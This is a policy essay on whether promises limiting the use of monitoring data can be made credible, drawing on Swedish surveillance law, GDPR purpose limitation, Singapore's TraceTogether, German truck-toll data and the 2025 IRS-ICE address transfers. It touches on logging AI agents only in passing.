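# Can limits on how AI monitoring outputs get used be made credible?

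## Use limits on monitoring and what makes one credible

Organisations that monitor people or machines often promise to use what they record only for one stated purpose. Such a promise is a use limit, a rule on what an organisation may do with records it has already collected. Governments, employers and AI companies all adopt use limits, usually to win acceptance for monitoring that people would otherwise resist. These promises are hard to trust because the organisation making the promise normally also keeps the records.

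Sweden, for example, has twice loosened limits on its surveillance. In 2008 it gave its signals-intelligence agency, the FRA, the power to collect communications from the fibre-optic cables that cross its borders. After a fierce public backlash, the government limited the collection to defence against foreign threats and barred the national police and the Security Service from directing it, though both could still receive reports relevant to their work. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces the later changes in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In 2013 the Security Service and a national police department gained the power to direct collection. To compensate, a new restriction barred them from receiving intelligence on matters under criminal investigation. The government later found this impractical, because the FRA would have had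 to stop reporting on a terrorist plot just when suspicion became strong enough for the police to open a case. In 2019 a narrower rule replaced the restriction and now keeps the intelligence only out of criminal investigations themselves.

Anyone who accepted cable surveillance in 2008 because the police could not direct it was relying on a rule that lasted five years. Singapore's government made a similar promise about contact-tracing data, and Meta made one to its staff about recordings of their work. What reason could anyone have to expect such a promise to hold when it is made?

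### The terms

A monitoring output is anything that monitoring produces, including raw recordings and logs and the scores, summaries and alerts that people or software make from them. Footage from an office camera is a monitoring output, and so is a punctuality score computed from it. Companies also monitor AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The outputs may then include the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The holder is the organisation that controls the outputs and has made or accepted the use limit.

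Use limits differ from collection limits, which restrict what the holder may record, and retention limits, which restrict how long it may keep a record. In a firm with cameras, keeping them out of the canteen is a collection limit, wiping the footage every night is a retention limit, and forbidding managers to consult the footage for disciplinary purposes is a use limit. A use limit is credible when observers have good reason to expect the holder to observe it even when breaking the limit would benefit the holder.

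Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or its data beyond the uses for which people accepted it. According to a Dutch report, *Function creep and privacy*, it happens when someone adds new functions to a system meant for other purposes, or links its data to a system with a different function. Scholars long used the term without analysing it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defined it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step seems like a small extension, but together the steps produce a different kind of system. Calling the change "creep" is partly a way to demand the debate that people skipped because each step was small. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions make creep look exceptional, when the capacity to take on new functions is a core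 feature of algorithmic systems. If the essay is right, drift is normal, and researchers need to explain why some limits held.

### Purpose limitation in European law

European data-protection law requires a form of use limit. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research and statistics count as compatible, subject to safeguards. Under a neighbouring clause, organisations may keep data in a form that identifies people for only as long as the purposes require.

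Purpose limitation is looser than the promise people usually hear, that data will be used "only for this". *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, points to a double negative in the wording. The law that preceded the GDPR prohibited incompatible uses instead of requiring compatible ones, which left some room for purposes nobody had mentioned at the start. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) read the GDPR the same way, as permitting changes of purpose under narrow conditions.

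Article 6(4) gives the test for telling the two apart. The controller, roughly the holder, must weigh five factors and any others that matter. The Working Party had proposed much the same list in 2013 and illustrated it with invented or altered cases. In one, a company puts a camera over its main entrance, with a sign saying it is for security. The recordings show the receptionist away from the desk, smoking and chatting, and other evidence shows that calls go unanswered. The question is whether the company may use the footage against the receptionist.

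The controller first considers any link between the old purpose and the new one. Guarding an entrance is unrelated to checking who answers the telephone. The Working Party contrasts this with the case of a government department that stores its employees' security-clearance certificates and later shows them to auditors. The audit checks that the clearances took place, so it follows from the original purpose.

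The next factor is the context of collection, especially the relationship between the two sides. A reasonable person who read the sign would expect only security monitoring, and an employee has little freedom to refuse. Earlier promises also count. The Working Party imagines a photo-sharing site that promises to share users' pictures only with people they choose, then two years later claims a licence to use every picture for any purpose. The old promise is evidence against the new use, so a published use limit can have legal effect later even if the holder meant it as advertising.

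The third factor is the nature of the data. The GDPR singles out special categories, such as health data and political opinions, along with data on criminal convictions. The Working Party held that more sensitive information leaves less scope for new uses. In its example, a bus company's drivers must by law blow into a breathalyser before each shift, and the company secretly uses the time stamps to catch latecomers.

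Fourth, the controller must consider the possible consequences for the people concerned. The receptionist and the bus drivers face discipline. Consequences can also favour the new use. Where a vehicle registry gives a manufacturer the addresses of people whose cars have a dangerous fault, the Working Party thought the transfer was probably compatible because the owners benefit.

The last factor is whether there are safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Good safeguards can make up for weakness on the other factors. For example, a transport department may use mobile-phone locations to find where drivers speed, a use few phone owners would expect, provided the phone company effectively anonymises the data first. The receptionist had no comparable protection, not even a notice that the camera might be used for other purposes.

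Every factor weighs against the company, and the Working Party found a strong indication of incompatibility. It called another case borderline, in which a housing department wants to search claims for housing grants for signs that landlords have split up old houses without fire precautions. The search might make tenants safer, but it might also expose them to penalties, and nobody applying for a grant would have foreseen it.

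The test has weak points as a source of credibility. The holder applies it first, to its own plans, and an outside authority may review the matter later or never. The result also depends heavily on how the holder worded its purpose. *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws* (von Grafenstein, 2018) treats the required precision of that wording as an open question, and the Working Party warned that a purely formal comparison of texts would encourage organisations to draft their purposes broadly. A more serious weakness is that Article 6(4) exempts new uses based on the person's consent or on a law that is a necessary and proportionate means to certain public objectives, so a government that wants the data for such an objective can legislate for it. The GDPR also protects only personal data, so it covers an AI agent's logs only so far as they contain information about people.

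### Limiting use instead of collection

American surveillance law has focused on how information is collected, while European law regulates collection and use together. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but once officials have obtained information lawfully, they are generally free to use it as they like. Kerr (2011) argued in *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law* that computers had made this focus on collection obsolete.

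Kerr reasons that when a person did the watching, surveillance had a single step, in which the watcher saw something and told others. Computer surveillance has four steps. A machine collects data, a machine processes them, a person inside the programme sees the result, and the information or some action based on it leaves the government. The benefit arises largely at the processing step, where many records of low sensitivity combine to reveal what would once have required far more intrusive methods. A law that blocks collection forfeits that benefit. Where the public need is great and the system works, Kerr would allow wide collection and place strict rules on the later steps, above all on disclosure. Kerr concedes that rules governing only later use can permit abuse, since a government can misuse the evidence it has collected.

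Kerr argues for use limits through an imagined system called MONITOR. In 2030, facing a terrorist threat, the US government makes subway passengers use cards that their fingerprints activate, and logs every entry and exit. The system catches a cell carrying bomb materials. The FBI then asks for the fingerprints, and the president agrees for serious crimes only, but the crimes solved range from murder down to mail fraud and tax evasion. One official flags his wife's card to follow her around Washington, and another loses a laptop holding millions of sets of fingerprints. Kerr blames the lack of clear limits. In Kerr's view, a flat rule against disclosure to criminal investigators would have prevented the spread to ordinary crimes, and Congress should write such rules into the statute that authorises the collection. Kerr doubts that courts could set these limits, because most of what the government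 collects lies outside the Fourth Amendment as judges now read it, and disclosures vary too much for a general standard of reasonableness.

Simmons (2017) argues in *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* that most use restrictions lack a sound basis in legal doctrine and would be bad policy. In Simmons's view, they would discourage tighter limits on data collection, leave the government holding vast amounts of private data, and sometimes hinder legitimate police work.

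MONITOR is a harder test of Kerr's proposal than Kerr acknowledges. The programme was restricted to serious crimes, and that limit did not hold. A statutory ban would be firmer, since a president could not lift it alone, but Kerr's essay offers little to stop a later Congress from repealing it in an emergency. The official who spied on a spouse is a separate problem. Clearer rules would not have stopped someone who must have known that this was not part of the job, and Kerr relies on enforcement and harsh penalties for such cases.

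Simmons's first objection is a prediction about politics, and Swedish history gives it some support, because the 2008 boundary served to quiet opposition to the collection itself. The objection about possession is more fundamental. Loosening a use limit opens the entire archive, including records of people who spoke or travelled in reliance on the old rule. Legislators can loosen collection limits too, but that affects only what is collected afterwards. From 1973, Swedish law confined preventive telephone surveillance to a handful of foreigners whom the state regarded as terrorists but could not deport, usually three people a year at most. Committees refused to widen the power after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, but a new act widened it in 2007, and the government cited the old exception as a precedent. The new act could not recover calls that nobody had recorded in 1990.

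The objection about police work fits poorly with the other two. A use limit that never obstructed a legitimate aim would forbid only things that no respectable person wanted to do. But the objection does identify where the pressure on use limits will come from, since Sweden dropped its 2013 restriction because it hindered police work. Simmons's preference for collection limits also has least to offer where a system cannot work without the record. A firm that wants to catch an AI agent misbehaving has to log what the agent does. It can trim the log and delete it early, but while the log exists, only a use limit prevents its use for other purposes.

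Lipman (2018), in *Protecting Privacy with Fourth Amendment Use Restrictions*, argues that American courts can restrict both the collection of information and its use. Lipman counts as "use" anything done with information after its acquisition, including keeping it. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a hospital had tested pregnant patients' urine and passed the results to people outside medicine. On Lipman's reading, the Supreme Court prohibited that use while silently letting the collection continue. Lipman expects more such rulings because many new threats are new uses of old equipment, such as facial recognition run on existing traffic cameras. Lipman argues that if a court can realistically forbid the collection, it should find that the planned use makes the collection unreasonable, and that otherwise it should treat the use as a search in its own right. Judges are harder to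 lobby than legislators, which would help credibility, but the approach depends on the Court openly adopting a power it has so far exercised only implicitly.

Kerr's programme succeeds only if use limits are kept, and Simmons's objections to it are much weaker if they are. Their dispute about where to regulate therefore depends on whether a commitment to those limits can be credible.

### A promise made before the data exist

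A holder promises to limit how it uses monitoring data before it has any. At that point, the promise helps it get consent, and it would gain nothing by breaking it. The promise is sincere and sensible when made, but once the holder has both the data and the consent, keeping the promise may no longer be in its interest. Economists call this a commitment problem.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses a stylised example to show that a limit can collapse in this way without anyone changing their mind. A town considers installing street cameras that would overwrite their tapes daily and have no face recognition. Of the voters, 20% oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras with exactly these limits, and 60% would be happy to have archiving and face recognition as well. In each of the last two groups, 30% think any cameras are too expensive. The limited scheme therefore gets 0.7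 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 56% of the vote, whereas the unlimited scheme, if proposed at the outset, would have got 0.7 × 60% = 42%. A few years later, the town has already paid for the cameras, so the cost objection is gone and archiving and face recognition win with 60%. The voters who wanted only limited cameras helped bring about the result they most opposed by voting for the first scheme.

Volokh mentions two ways to avoid the second step. A constitution might forbid it, or the government might deliberately buy cameras that are incompatible with the technology that step requires. Both limit the later choice by putting something in place at the time of the promise that a later majority cannot easily undo.

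For a holder that contemplates breaking a rule still in force, a simple inequality captures the temptation. Let *B* be the gain from the breach, *p* the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and *L* the loss to the holder if that happens, including fines, lawsuits and departing customers. Breach pays when

*B* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from a breach is *B* = 10 and the penalty is *L* = 100. The limit then deters breaches only if *p*, the chance of detection and punishment, exceeds 10%. An audit log records who searched or opened the monitoring outputs, when, and for what stated reason. If the log would expose half of all breaches but the authorities punish only one exposed breach in ten, *p* is 5% and the expected penalty is 5, which is less than the gain. If an emergency raises the gain to 120, even a certain penalty of 100 is too small to deter a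 breach, so a limit that is credible in ordinary years can fail when people most need it.

The inequality treats the holder as a single calculating actor, which real organisations are not. Kerr's jealous official gains personally from a breach while the agency bears most of the loss, so a large penalty on the agency may do little to deter the official unless the agency passes it on.

Even a fairly strong limit becomes more likely to be breached the longer it has to last. If, again for illustration, the chance of a breach is 2% each year and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one breach in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. To keep the 30-year risk below 5%, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.17%, or one in 585. Real risks cluster around wars, attacks and changes of government, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Retention limits support use limits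 well because they reduce how much a breach can expose. If the holder deletes every record after a year, a breach in year 30 is just as likely as before, but it exposes one year of records instead of thirty.

### Four ways a limit fails

The inequality covers only open breach, where the holder or someone inside it breaks a rule that is still in force. The bus company did this when it used breathalyser data to check punctuality, and so did the official who tracked his wife. Detection and punishment are the natural remedies.

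They do not protect against lawful changes to the rule. When the holder or a legislature amends the limit by the proper procedure, nobody breaches it and *L* is close to zero. The photo-sharing site tried this with its new privacy policy, though the Working Party doubted that it would succeed. Public bodies have long found this easier. A 1974 Council of Europe resolution allowed them to use data for new purposes simply by amending the data bank's rules. Purpose limitation itself can also be revised. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the British version of the EU law, now has an added Article 8A with its own compatibility test. Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep, in which surveillance powers spread to new aims or people, from "safeguard rollbacks", in which the aims stay much the same but the protections weaken. Rollbacks typically begin with a complaint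 that the safeguards make the power ineffective.

Reinterpretation widens what a rule covers without changing its wording. In MONITOR, "serious crimes" came to include mail fraud. The Working Party describes a department store that told customers it might use loyalty-card data for "marketing purposes", then used the data to predict which of them were pregnant. Technology can also widen a rule's coverage without anyone reinterpreting it. Swedish legislators kept describing communications metadata as much less sensitive than content, in nearly the same words, even after metadata had grown from the numbers dialled on a landline to records that could locate a mobile phone minute by minute.

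Finally, a court order or a statute can override a company's promise to its users and compel it to hand over the outputs. The GDPR accepts compliance with a legal obligation as a lawful ground for processing. Even a sincere company then has an incentive to break its promise, because it would be penalized for keeping it. Only a holder that lacks the data or cannot read them is safe from such an order.

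One promise can fail in several of these ways in turn, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case: who holds the data, what binds the holder, who can change the rule, and who would notice a breach. In Sweden, the FRA held the intercepted traffic, and the law and the government's assurances bound it. The state that wanted the intelligence could also rewrite the rules, and European courts were the main outside check. The changes of 2013 and 2019 were not secret, but Naarttijärvi observes that such rollbacks are so complex and technical that they seldom attract political or public interest.

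## Contact tracing in Singapore and truck tolls in Germany

Police in many countries can order anyone who holds evidence to hand it over. This power applies to every database, including those created after the legislature granted the power, unless another law exempts it. Singapore's ministers promised that Covid-19 contact-tracing data would be used only for contact tracing, but they did not change the police power, and in early 2021 they had to withdraw the promise. Germany records truck journeys to charge tolls. Its parliament wrote into the toll statute that nobody may obtain the data under any other law, and that bar has lasted since 2004 with one narrow, temporary exception.

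### Singapore's assurance

TraceTogether, the Singaporean government's contact-tracing system, ran on a phone app or a small token that people carried. The devices detected one another over Bluetooth, so contact tracers could work out who had been near an infected person. A companion system, SafeEntry, logged people's visits to shops, offices and other premises.

From at least mid-2020 several ministers gave blanket assurances that TraceTogether data would serve only to trace Covid-19 cases, as the opposition MP Sylvia Lim reminded Parliament in a speech on the later bill (Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). The assurances had no legal force against the police. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code allows officers of sergeant's rank and above to order the production of data, and they may demand it from anyone. No statute exempted TraceTogether, so the ordinary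 rule applied. The ministers had described what the government intended to do with the data, but a minister cannot suspend an act of parliament by making a statement. (Decentralised contact-tracing apps reduce the problem by giving no central authority a readable record.)

The gap became public in January 2021, when the Ministry of Home Affairs answered a parliamentary question about police use of the data. On 5 January two ministers told Parliament that the police would use the data only for serious offences. Three days later the government body responsible for the system admitted its "error in not stating" that the Criminal Procedure Code applied, and promised legislation (Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021)). Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament that he had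 forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances.

If that account is accurate, the promise was untrue from the start, so this was not a commitment problem. Lim asked why no one in the government had corrected it in all those months. The police presumably knew their own powers. But no official was clearly responsible for correcting the minister, and doing so would have embarrassed the government and discouraged people from using the app during an epidemic.

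Desmond Tan, a minister of state at the Ministry of Home Affairs, told Parliament that the police had requested TraceTogether data only once, for a murder committed in May 2020 (Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). The suspect's phone did not have the app, and the request produced no useful data. Tan therefore defended police access with hypothetical cases. In one, terrorists had struck and the police were trying to prevent a second attack. Contact data might reveal the rest of the cell, and Tan believed that no member of the House would refuse the police that data. He also circulated an example for each type of crime that the bill covered.

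Lim doubted that the data would often be decisive, since people switched off Bluetooth or left their tokens at home. She pointed out that Australia had chosen not to let police use its contact-tracing data to investigate other matters. Tan replied that every country was different and that Singapore owed its safety to its own approach to law enforcement. That reply supports general police powers but does not show that police needed this database. The terrorism example is stronger. A flat ban would apply in that case too, and a government should not promise such a ban if it would not enforce it then.

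### The law of February 2021

The government introduced its bill on 1 February under a certificate of urgency, which allows a bill to pass through all three readings in one sitting. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, sets out the terms. Public agencies could use identifiable contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, except that the police could use them to investigate and prosecute seven categories of serious offence:

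- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting life-threatening injury
- drug offences punishable by death
- escape from custody, where the escapee is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

These restrictions applied regardless of any other written law. An official or contractor who used or disclosed the data without authority faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The restrictions did not cover data that no longer identified anyone, which agencies could still use for epidemiological research or to see whether businesses' safety measures were working.

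The law allowed police uses that ministers had ruled out in 2020. It still narrowed police powers, because before it passed the police could demand the data for offences outside the seven categories too. Lim acknowledged that the government was making serious efforts to narrow its powers, and her party supported the bill.

Under the procedure Tan described, an officer of inspector's rank or above would have to make each request, and the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it. The agencies holding the data could not lawfully supply them for an offence outside the list. The police would encrypt whatever they extracted and log which officers opened it. If prosecutors relied on the data in court, the judge would see whether the offence qualified. Lim had asked who would certify that a crime was on the list, and argued that the investigator should not decide alone. The procedure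 meets that objection by giving several people the chance to refuse an improper request. But all of them except the judge work for the government, and the judge sees only data that reach a trial.

The limit itself had gaps. Tan said that if prosecutors tried a serious and a minor offence together, it would not be feasible to keep the data out of the case on the minor one. The bill also described categories of offence instead of citing sections of the criminal law. Lim objected to the wording "such as rape or sexual assault by penetration" because it made those two crimes examples, not a complete list. She asked whether the category would include other sexual assaults on mentally disabled victims, and Tan answered that it would not. His answer may have settled how the police would behave, but it was another ministerial assurance, and the statute's wording still allowed a broader reading.

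Some MPs wanted to add molestation and offences against vulnerable people to the list. Tan conceded that the data would help to solve such crimes, but refused because they were less serious than the seven categories. Legislators sympathetic to victims were thus pressing to widen the limit before it became law. The law gave some protection, since ministers could not change the list by regulation and any extension would have to pass through Parliament in public.

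Public reaction is hard to judge from the government's figures. MDDI reported on 1 February that more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token, and that digital tools had cut average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. The disclosure did not cause the system to collapse, but the 80% figure counts everyone who had ever obtained the app or a token, so it would not fall if people grew suspicious and stopped using them.

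The government also promised to shut the systems down after the pandemic and to delete the identifiable data as soon as practicable. TraceTogether already deleted the encrypted records on people's own devices after 25 days. Lim noticed that this could hurt defendants, because a lawyer who joined a case some weeks after the arrest might find that records clearing the client were gone. When the government retired TraceTogether in February 2023, it said that it had deleted the identifiable data from its servers, but the public had little means of checking this.

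### How Germany records trucks

German truck toll data reveal more about a driver's movements than their purpose suggests. Most trucks carry a unit that determines their position and calculates the charge automatically. Drivers without one can book a route in advance. A third method uses an app on the driver's own phone. The government prepared the legal basis for it in a draft of a fourth act amending the toll laws, *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2025). The phone sends status data to the operator every five to ten minutes during the journey, and enforcement cameras check the truck by its number plate.

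*Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists the toll records and considers whether prosecutors could use them. For billing, the operator recorded the route, the place and time of payment, the number plate and the features of the truck that determined the price. For enforcement, the authorities could also hold a picture of the vehicle and the driver's name. The service concluded that these were personal data from which someone could reconstruct the movements of a vehicle or its driver.

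### The bar on other laws

Germany's first attempt at a use limit was in a statute but had a gap much like Singapore's. The original toll act provided that data from charging and enforcement could be used exclusively for those purposes, but it did not settle whether this restriction prevailed over the Code of Criminal Procedure. In August 2003 police were investigating the theft of a container truck fitted with a toll unit. The local court in Gummersbach read the restriction narrowly, in light of the Code's rules on telecommunications data, and ordered the seizure of the toll records.

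The federal data-protection commissioner asked parliament to clarify the point, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence that reads, in translation, "Transfer, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions is impermissible." It made a matching change for the data collected in enforcement. The rule on charging data is now in section 4(3) of the federal trunk road toll act (Bundesfernstraßenmautgesetz), which replaced the original statute.

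The research service explained why the sentence works. The toll act and the Code of Criminal Procedure are both ordinary federal statutes, so neither outranks the other. When two such statutes conflict, German lawyers apply the more specific one over the more general, and the later over the earlier. The toll act was more specific, and parliament had amended it more recently. It also took precedence over the general data-protection act of the time, which made an exception to purpose limitation for prosecuting offences and could otherwise have allowed the data to be used for that purpose. The new wording also prevented courts from repeating what the Gummersbach court had done, because a court may interpret a statute so as to avoid a conflict with the constitution, but may not contradict clear wording and the evident intention of the legislature.

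In 2005 a truck driver used his vehicle to kill someone, and the bar prevented prosecutors from using toll data in the investigation. After public criticism, the research service considered whether the bar was constitutional. The state's duty to prosecute crime might require it to make all the data it holds available, at least for grave offences. But the state compels drivers to supply toll data, and the Constitutional Court requires the legislature to define precisely what the state may do with data obtained by compulsion. The service thought the bar might become constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only possible way to solve a capital crime. It found too little evidence that this was such a case, and judged the bar constitutional.

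The same paper did suggest that parliament consider bringing the toll act into line with general data-protection law, which would have given prosecutors access to the data. The Federal Criminal Police Office also called for access to toll data in 2014, soon after the government's plan for a car toll became known. The car toll never came into force, because the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 2019, and the bar on truck data remained in place.

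### A temporary exception

The exception that parliament eventually made was for checks on cabotage, which is haulage within one country by a firm from another, and did not benefit the police. In 2021 the transport committee added it to a bill that mainly implemented European rules on toll systems, and explained it in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). EU law generally allows a foreign truck three cabotage trips within seven days of an international delivery. Inspectors relied on freight papers, which dishonest firms could hide or falsify, and most trucks' tachographs did not yet record positions reliably.

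The exception let the federal office for goods transport, which already held the toll data, check when and where a truck had crossed the border, but only if it suspected a cabotage offence. The office could consult only the number plate and the position data from the first tolled stretch after entry and the last before exit. The power ended on 31 December 2025, by which time the committee expected new tachographs to make the toll data unnecessary. The governing parties voted for the bill. The liberal FDP voted against it, observing among other things that this use of toll data raised data-protection questions.

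Inspectors could consult toll data about an illegal delivery run while detectives investigating a murder still could not, which is odd if one ranks purposes by importance. The result makes more sense as administrative convenience, because the cabotage power stayed within the office that ran the toll. It also shows how a narrow use can be approved when a general one cannot, since few people will mobilise to defend the privacy of border crossings by trucks suspected of breaking haulage rules.

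German hauliers, who compete with the firms that the checks target, then asked for a broader exception. Their association, the BGL, argued in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) that the requirement of suspicion defeated the purpose of the exception. Suspicion usually arose from a roadside check, and such checks were rare with about 800,000 trucks on the roads every day. The association proposed dropping both the requirement and the end date. It also stressed that the data related to vehicles, although the parliamentary research service had classified the data as personal twenty years earlier.

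Parliament left both the bar and the exception's end date unchanged in its amending act of 1 December 2025 (Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025)), so the cabotage exception lapsed on schedule. This was probably not an oversight, given the association's request and the fact that the same act extended another provision due to expire on 31 December 2025, the toll exemption for emission-free trucks, to June 2031. In July 2026 the association was still lobbying to open the data, according to its entry in the parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026)), which suggests that the bar still stood.

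The end date mattered because supporters needed another vote to keep the new use, whereas function creep normally continues until a majority votes to stop it. The supporters may have lost mainly because the new tachographs offered another source of evidence, and not because parliament had become more protective of the toll data.

The toll system expanded while the bar stayed in place. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023), the government's draft of the previous amending act, extended the toll from vehicles of at least 7.5 tonnes to those above 3.5 tonnes from July 2024, with an exemption for tradespeople's smaller vehicles. Other uses had until then required anonymised data, but the draft also provided for pseudonymised data, for instance to measure how full truck parks were. Such uses do not help anyone investigate a named driver,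 but pseudonymised records are easier to trace back to a vehicle than anonymous ones.

### What the override changes

Supporters of police access made much the same argument in both countries, that a grave crime might go unsolved because the state refused to look at data it already had. In Singapore, the police needed no vote to use the data, because they already had access and the ministers' assurance had not removed it. In Germany after 2004, parliament would have had to change the law to give the police access, and it did not do so despite more than twenty years of occasional pressure.

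Germany already had a statute limiting what toll data could be used for in 2003, but the court in the Gummersbach case still ordered their seizure. The limit became effective when parliament specified that it overrode all other laws, which suggests that the override made the difference. Singapore did the same in 2021, with exceptions for serious crime, and its narrower promise was then legally firmer than the broad one it replaced.

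Two cases cannot show that the override alone explains Germany's record. Toll data cover trucks rather than the whole population, and investigators often have other evidence. Defenders of the ban could also cite the Constitutional Court's demand for precisely defined purposes, an argument that a statute alone would not have given them.

An override clause protects data against existing laws but not against a later amendment. Singapore could legislate in a single sitting, and Germany's governing parties added the cabotage exception to a technical bill in committee. Either legislature could repeal its limit in the same way, and the repeal would expose only the data the holder still had. The German government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021), required the operator to anonymise position data as soon as it had identified the tolled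 stretches, and to delete the data within 120 days. Billing and enforcement records can be kept longer, and in 2005 the law allowed the holders to keep some of them for three to six years.

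## US tax records and immigration enforcement

US law has required tax records to be kept confidential since 1976, with criminal penalties for federal employees who wilfully disclose them. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sent the addresses of 47,289 taxpayers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. This limit was law, unlike the Singaporean ministers' assurances of 2020, and courts later found that the transfer had probably violated it. ICE had held the data for more than three months by the time a court first intervened.

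### Section 6103

Congress wrote the limit into section 6103 of the tax code after the Watergate scandal, when the White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list" (Edwards 2026, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*). Section 6103 makes returns and "return information" confidential and bars federal employees from disclosing them unless the code allows it. Return information includes almost everything the IRS holds about a taxpayer, from name and address to income and debts.

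The rule also applies to agencies that receive tax data. Talwani, a federal district judge in Boston, wrote in the 2026 ruling *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* that these agencies must log disclosures, store the data securely, restrict access to people whose duties require it, and return the data or make it impossible to disclose after use.

Investigators of crimes unrelated to tax normally need a court order to see what a taxpayer told the IRS. The judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime, and that investigators cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. To use tax records to find a fugitive, they need a court order and a federal felony arrest warrant. But subsection (i)(2) requires no court order for information that came to the IRS from someone other than the taxpayer, such as papers that police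 seized in a raid. The head of an agency, its inspector general or certain Justice Department officials must ask for it in writing and give:

- the taxpayer's name and address
- the tax periods concerned
- the statute under which the agency is investigating
- the specific reason why the information is or may be relevant

The IRS may then disclose the information only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal investigation or proceeding, who may use it solely for that purpose. Deportation is a civil process, so the exception does not cover it.

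Information from the taxpayer needs a court order, but a clause in (i)(2) provides that a taxpayer's identity, which includes a mailing address, does not count as such information, even though taxpayers supply their own addresses. According to a 1982 White House memorandum that Talwani quotes, the clause exists because the IRS could hardly hand over a third party's papers about someone without identifying that person. On that reading, an agency may receive an address along with other information but may not ask for an address alone.

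The IRS long followed this reading and instructed staff in its manual to refuse requests for an address alone. When it proposed a taxpayer number in 1995 for people without Social Security numbers, it said that the numbers were for tax use only and that section 6103 strictly prohibited disclosure to other agencies. Everyone who earns income in the United States owes tax on it regardless of immigration status, and millions of noncitizens filed returns on the understanding that the IRS would not share their information with other agencies. The IRS's assurance went further than the statute, which allows disclosure for any federal crime, including immigration crimes, if the request is valid.

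### The agreement and the matching

On 18 February 2025 ICE asked the IRS to help it locate about 700,000 people with final orders of removal. Some IRS employees left during the negotiations, but the agencies signed an agreement on 7 April. It covered people under criminal investigation, chiefly for wilfully staying in the country more than 90 days after a final removal order. ICE would supply the items that (i)(2) requires, the date of each removal order and the names of the officers on the case, and would attest that only officers working on criminal matters would use any addresses it received. The IRS would check each request, return defective ones and, for the rest, send the person's last known address. Ten days after the signing, the IRS deleted the rule against address-only requests from its manual.

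ICE's first request under the agreement, on 5 June, covered "the full alien population" of 7,615,279 people. ICE said it did not have everyone's address and wanted to "enrich the data". The IRS rejected the request two days later. It also found a second request, for about 7.3 million records, deficient because it did not come from the head of the agency, gave no specific reason, named no investigating officers and lacked the attestation. On 27 June ICE sent a list of about 1.28 million people, and IRS staff decided that this request substantially complied. The request named a single recipient for all the addresses, an assistant director in ICE's enforcement division.

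The IRS first removed people who had not overstayed a removal order by more than 90 days, since they could not have committed the offence. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS then matched the remaining people to its records. If ICE had supplied a Social Security number, the IRS looked for a record with the same name and taxpayer number. If it found one, it disclosed the last known address without comparing it with the address from ICE. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a US postal code. These matches produced 42,695 (90.3%) of the 47,289 addresses that the IRS disclosed on 7 August, and a second method produced the rest.

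The appeals court noted that the digits did not have to form a real postal code, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026). A district judge observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address.

A name and a Social Security number probably identify a person more reliably than an old address does, so the missing check may not have led the IRS to send ICE many wrong people's details. But requiring an address also makes the agency show that it already has some information about the person. Without that requirement, an agency with a long list of names and numbers can use the IRS to look up addresses.

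### Two counts of the error

On 11 February 2026 the government told the courts that the IRS had answered some ICE requests that contained incomplete or insufficient addresses. Some entries read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name or number. Dottie Romo, the IRS's chief risk and control officer, estimated that this affected less than 5% of the 47,289 people, or at most 2,364. The government called the disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy (Shaw 2026, *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*).

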